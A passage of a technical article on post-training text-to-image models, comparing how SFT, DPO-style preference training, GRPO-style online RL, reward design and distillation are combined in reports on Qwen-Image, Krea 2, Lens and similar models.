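HERO also used about 500 human judgements to reduce nudity, which raised the share of safe images on 14 risky prompts from 57.5% to 87.0%. D3PO, an earlier method that also used human feedback, needed about 5,000 judgements to reach 33.3% on hands. At five seconds per image, that is about seven hours of work, compared with a little over an hour and a half for HERO on the same task.

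On the last two prompts in the table, SFT on four images achieved almost 90% of HERO's gain. It did much worse on the rose and the cat. But a first round of 64 images would have contained more than 20 good ones for each of these four prompts, and Hiranaka and colleagues did not try SFT on all the good images.

HERO's success rates also include the benefit of the saved seeds, because the final test images started from them. The model would probably do less well from random noise. The people who gave the feedback also judged the results, which is reasonable when the aim is to please one person, the case where HERO is most useful. For example, two evaluators of the train-window prompt liked different scenery, one green and one snowy, and each got a model that also applied that preference to a prompt about a hiker.

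### The stages in released models

Companies that release image models mostly use reward models to score outputs during RL. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compares ten technical reports published between April 2025 and April 2026. All ten models went through pre-training, continued training on better data, SFT and RL, in that order. The RL stage generally combined DPO with GRPO. The reports are good evidence of what companies do, but not good evidence that this order is best, since the companies read each other's reports and may have copied it.

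Five reports show how the stages differ in practice. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* and *Ovis-Image Technical Report* are from 2025. *Lens*, *Krea 2 Technical Report* (by Lee, Millon and colleagues) and the report on Qwen-Image-2.0-RL are from May and June 2026.

| Model | SFT | DPO-style training | Online RL | Rewards in online RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Clear, bright, detailed, photorealistic images chosen by people | Relatively large scale | GRPO, for small refinements | A reward model |
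| Ovis-Image | Images with instruction-style prompts | Pairs from people and models | GRPO | Several reward models |
| Lens | None | None | DiffusionNFT | Requirements checked by GPT-4.1-mini |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-RL | Starts from Qwen-Image-2.0-Base | None | Based on GRPO | Match to the prompt, aesthetics, portraits |
| Krea 2 | Small hand-picked set | Synthetic pairs, then human choices | Similar to GRPO | Aesthetics, match to the prompt, written text, defects |

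The companies mostly use SFT to improve the look of images. Qwen-Image's developers designed their SFT stage to make images more realistic and detailed. Lee and colleagues at Krea say SFT moves the model towards attractive images and corrects excessive saturation and texture problems in earlier checkpoints. SFT on a model's own samples often increases saturation, so the choice of training images probably matters more here than the loss. Ovis-Image's developers credit SFT with improving both prompt accuracy and appearance. These are companies' accounts of their own models, not findings from ablations, which remove one stage and compare the results.

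Companies that use DPO run it next, because training on stored pairs takes little compute. Qwen-Image's developers give this reason for using DPO at a larger scale and running GRPO last. Krea first trains on synthetic pairs, most of which include at least one image from the current model. It then trains only on choices made by its own staff, who know the model's tendencies.

Krea's developers found that DPO often made their model less likely to generate either image in a preference pair. As the model drifted from what it had learned in pre-training, fine-grained artifacts appeared in its images. They added a loss term to limit the drift, but their account of this stage includes no measurements of the effect.

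### Rewards and tuning

Krea's RL stage relies mostly on an aesthetic reward. It also uses a prompt reward, which breaks each prompt into requirements that a judge can check. With those two rewards alone, the model learned to make images that looked fine at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. General-purpose judges often missed these defects, so Krea trained a separate reward model to detect them.

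Xu and colleagues at Qwen also combine several rewards, but normalise each one within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_k(x_i) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of reward $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its mean and standard deviation in the group. Normalizing keeps a reward that uses large numbers from dominating the others. The weights depend on the kind of prompt, so the portrait reward counts more for portraits. The drawback of normalizing is that small errors in one reward can count as much as real differences in another.

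The two companies disagree about how to train an aesthetic reward. Krea trains on choices between two images. Xu and colleagues prefer ratings from 1 to 5, and show sample images that look better after RL with a reward trained on ratings. But they instructed annotators to put prompt accuracy first only when comparing pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using ratings.

They also disagree about classifier-free guidance:

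- At Qwen, guidance in both sampling and training made the images collapse. With no guidance in either, rewards kept rising, but the model forgot styles and the faces of celebrities. The team settled on guidance in sampling only.
- Krea found it best to leave guidance out of the whole RL stage.

Neither company publishes scores for these alternatives, but the disagreement suggests that settings do not transfer reliably between models, which adds to the work of RL. Tuning can be lighter on a single model, since Liu and colleagues changed only the weight of the KL penalty between their three tasks.

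The choice of sampling steps to train on also mattered at Qwen. The model generates each image in 40 steps, and training on all of them led to reward hacking within a few iterations. Xu and colleagues therefore train on a subset, mostly from the noisy early steps, when the layout forms.

### What the stages contribute

The clearest before-and-after figures come from Qwen. In blind votes on an arena website, the Elo rating rose from 1,115 for the base model to 1,193 for the final one, which gives the final model an expected win rate of about 61% against the base. On Qwen-Image-Bench, the overall score rose from 55.2 to 57.8 out of 100. Creative generation gained 6.7 points and real-world fidelity 4.3, while aesthetics and prompt accuracy gained only about 1.6 each, although each had its own reward. The final model was also distilled after RL, so these figures reflect the combined effect of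 both stages.

*Lens* ablates the RL prompts but not the RL stage itself. The model scored 0.930 on GenEval with all 8,406 prompts, 0.920 with half of them and 0.916 with a quarter. Leaving out the prompts about written text lowered accuracy on a text benchmark from 0.869 to 0.832. Variety in the prompts evidently helps, though the GenEval differences are small. Krea's account of its SFT, preference and RL stages has no ablation that isolates any of them.

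### Why supervised fine-tuning usually comes first

A common argument for the order is that online RL learns nothing from a group of images that all fail alike. Suppose the reward is pass or fail and each image succeeds with probability $p$. A group of $G$ images then contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The chance that a group of 24 images contains at least one success is 2% if one image in a thousand succeeds, 21% if one in a hundred does, and 92% if one in ten does. If SFT raised the success rate on a prompt from 0.1% to 10%, RL would get almost 40 times as many useful groups from the same number of images.

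Companies clearly run into this problem. Before RL, Xu and colleagues generate a group of images for each candidate prompt and keep the prompt only if the gap between the highest and lowest reward is large enough. Krea drops or gives less weight to prompts that are too easy or too hard, or whose images get scores that are too similar. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes SuperFlow, which generates more images for prompts whose rewards vary more.

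But the argument does not fit what companies say they use SFT for. It applies best to counts and positions, where every image in a group can fail. Qwen-Image and Krea 2 use SFT mainly for appearance, and aesthetic scores almost always differ a little between images, so RL would have something to learn from even without SFT. Krea's developers also say that the training before SFT is typically their last chance to add abilities such as text rendering and coverage of new subjects. If so, that earlier training does more than SFT to make hard prompts solvable.

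Lens shows that RL can work without a separate SFT stage. Its developers say that the pre-trained model already followed prompts closely and made varied images, but their visual quality was uneven and some had defects. Such a model gives RL plenty of good and bad images to compare. It had also learned from filtered images with captions averaging 109 words, so pre-training had already taught it some of what other models learn from SFT. A version trained with SFT before RL might have done better still, but the team did not train one.

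Other examples are weaker evidence. DDPO and Flow-GRPO also improved their models without a new SFT stage, but on narrower tasks. Ban and colleagues applied RL directly to FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, but these were finished public models that had probably already undergone some fine-tuning.

A more general reason to run SFT before RL is stability. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) presents SFT as a way to remove the worst failures, so that RL starts from a reliable model and does not drift into degenerate behaviour. The failures it lists include refusals and incoherent reasoning, which are odd for a video generator, so the argument may have come from work on language models without much adaptation.

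The KL penalty gives a more specific reason to do SFT first. It holds the model near its starting point during RL, so it makes sense to fix the general look of the images beforehand. SFT after RL could also undo some of the gains, because the denoising loss pulls the model towards the example images even if that makes it worse at counting. Cost is another reason to start with SFT, since a few thousand chosen images can change a model's style before the more expensive online stage begins. These reasons seem to fit the companies' use of SFT better than the argument about failed groups, but none of the five reports tests the reverse order.

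### Imitation after reinforcement learning

Some pipelines return to imitation at the end. Qwen trains one RL model for generating images and another for editing them, then combines them through on-policy distillation. A student model, which starts from the base model, generates its own images. At each point $x_{t_n}$ along the way, it learns to match the velocity that the RL model for that task would predict:

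$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_n \|v_\theta(x_{t_n},t_n,c) - v_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t_n},t_n,c)\|^2\right]$$

This is imitation on online data, and it needs no reward model. The student learns from a teacher's predictions at the points the student itself reaches, including those where it has gone wrong. Xu and colleagues report that the result beats a single RL run on both tasks, but they support this with sample images rather than scores.

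Lens and Krea 2 use distillation for speed instead. Lens-Turbo generates an image in 4 steps rather than 20, which cuts the time from 3.15 seconds to 0.84. Its GenEval score is 0.914, compared with 0.930 for the full model. The model therefore kept most of what it had learned about composition from RL after a further round of training without the RL reward.
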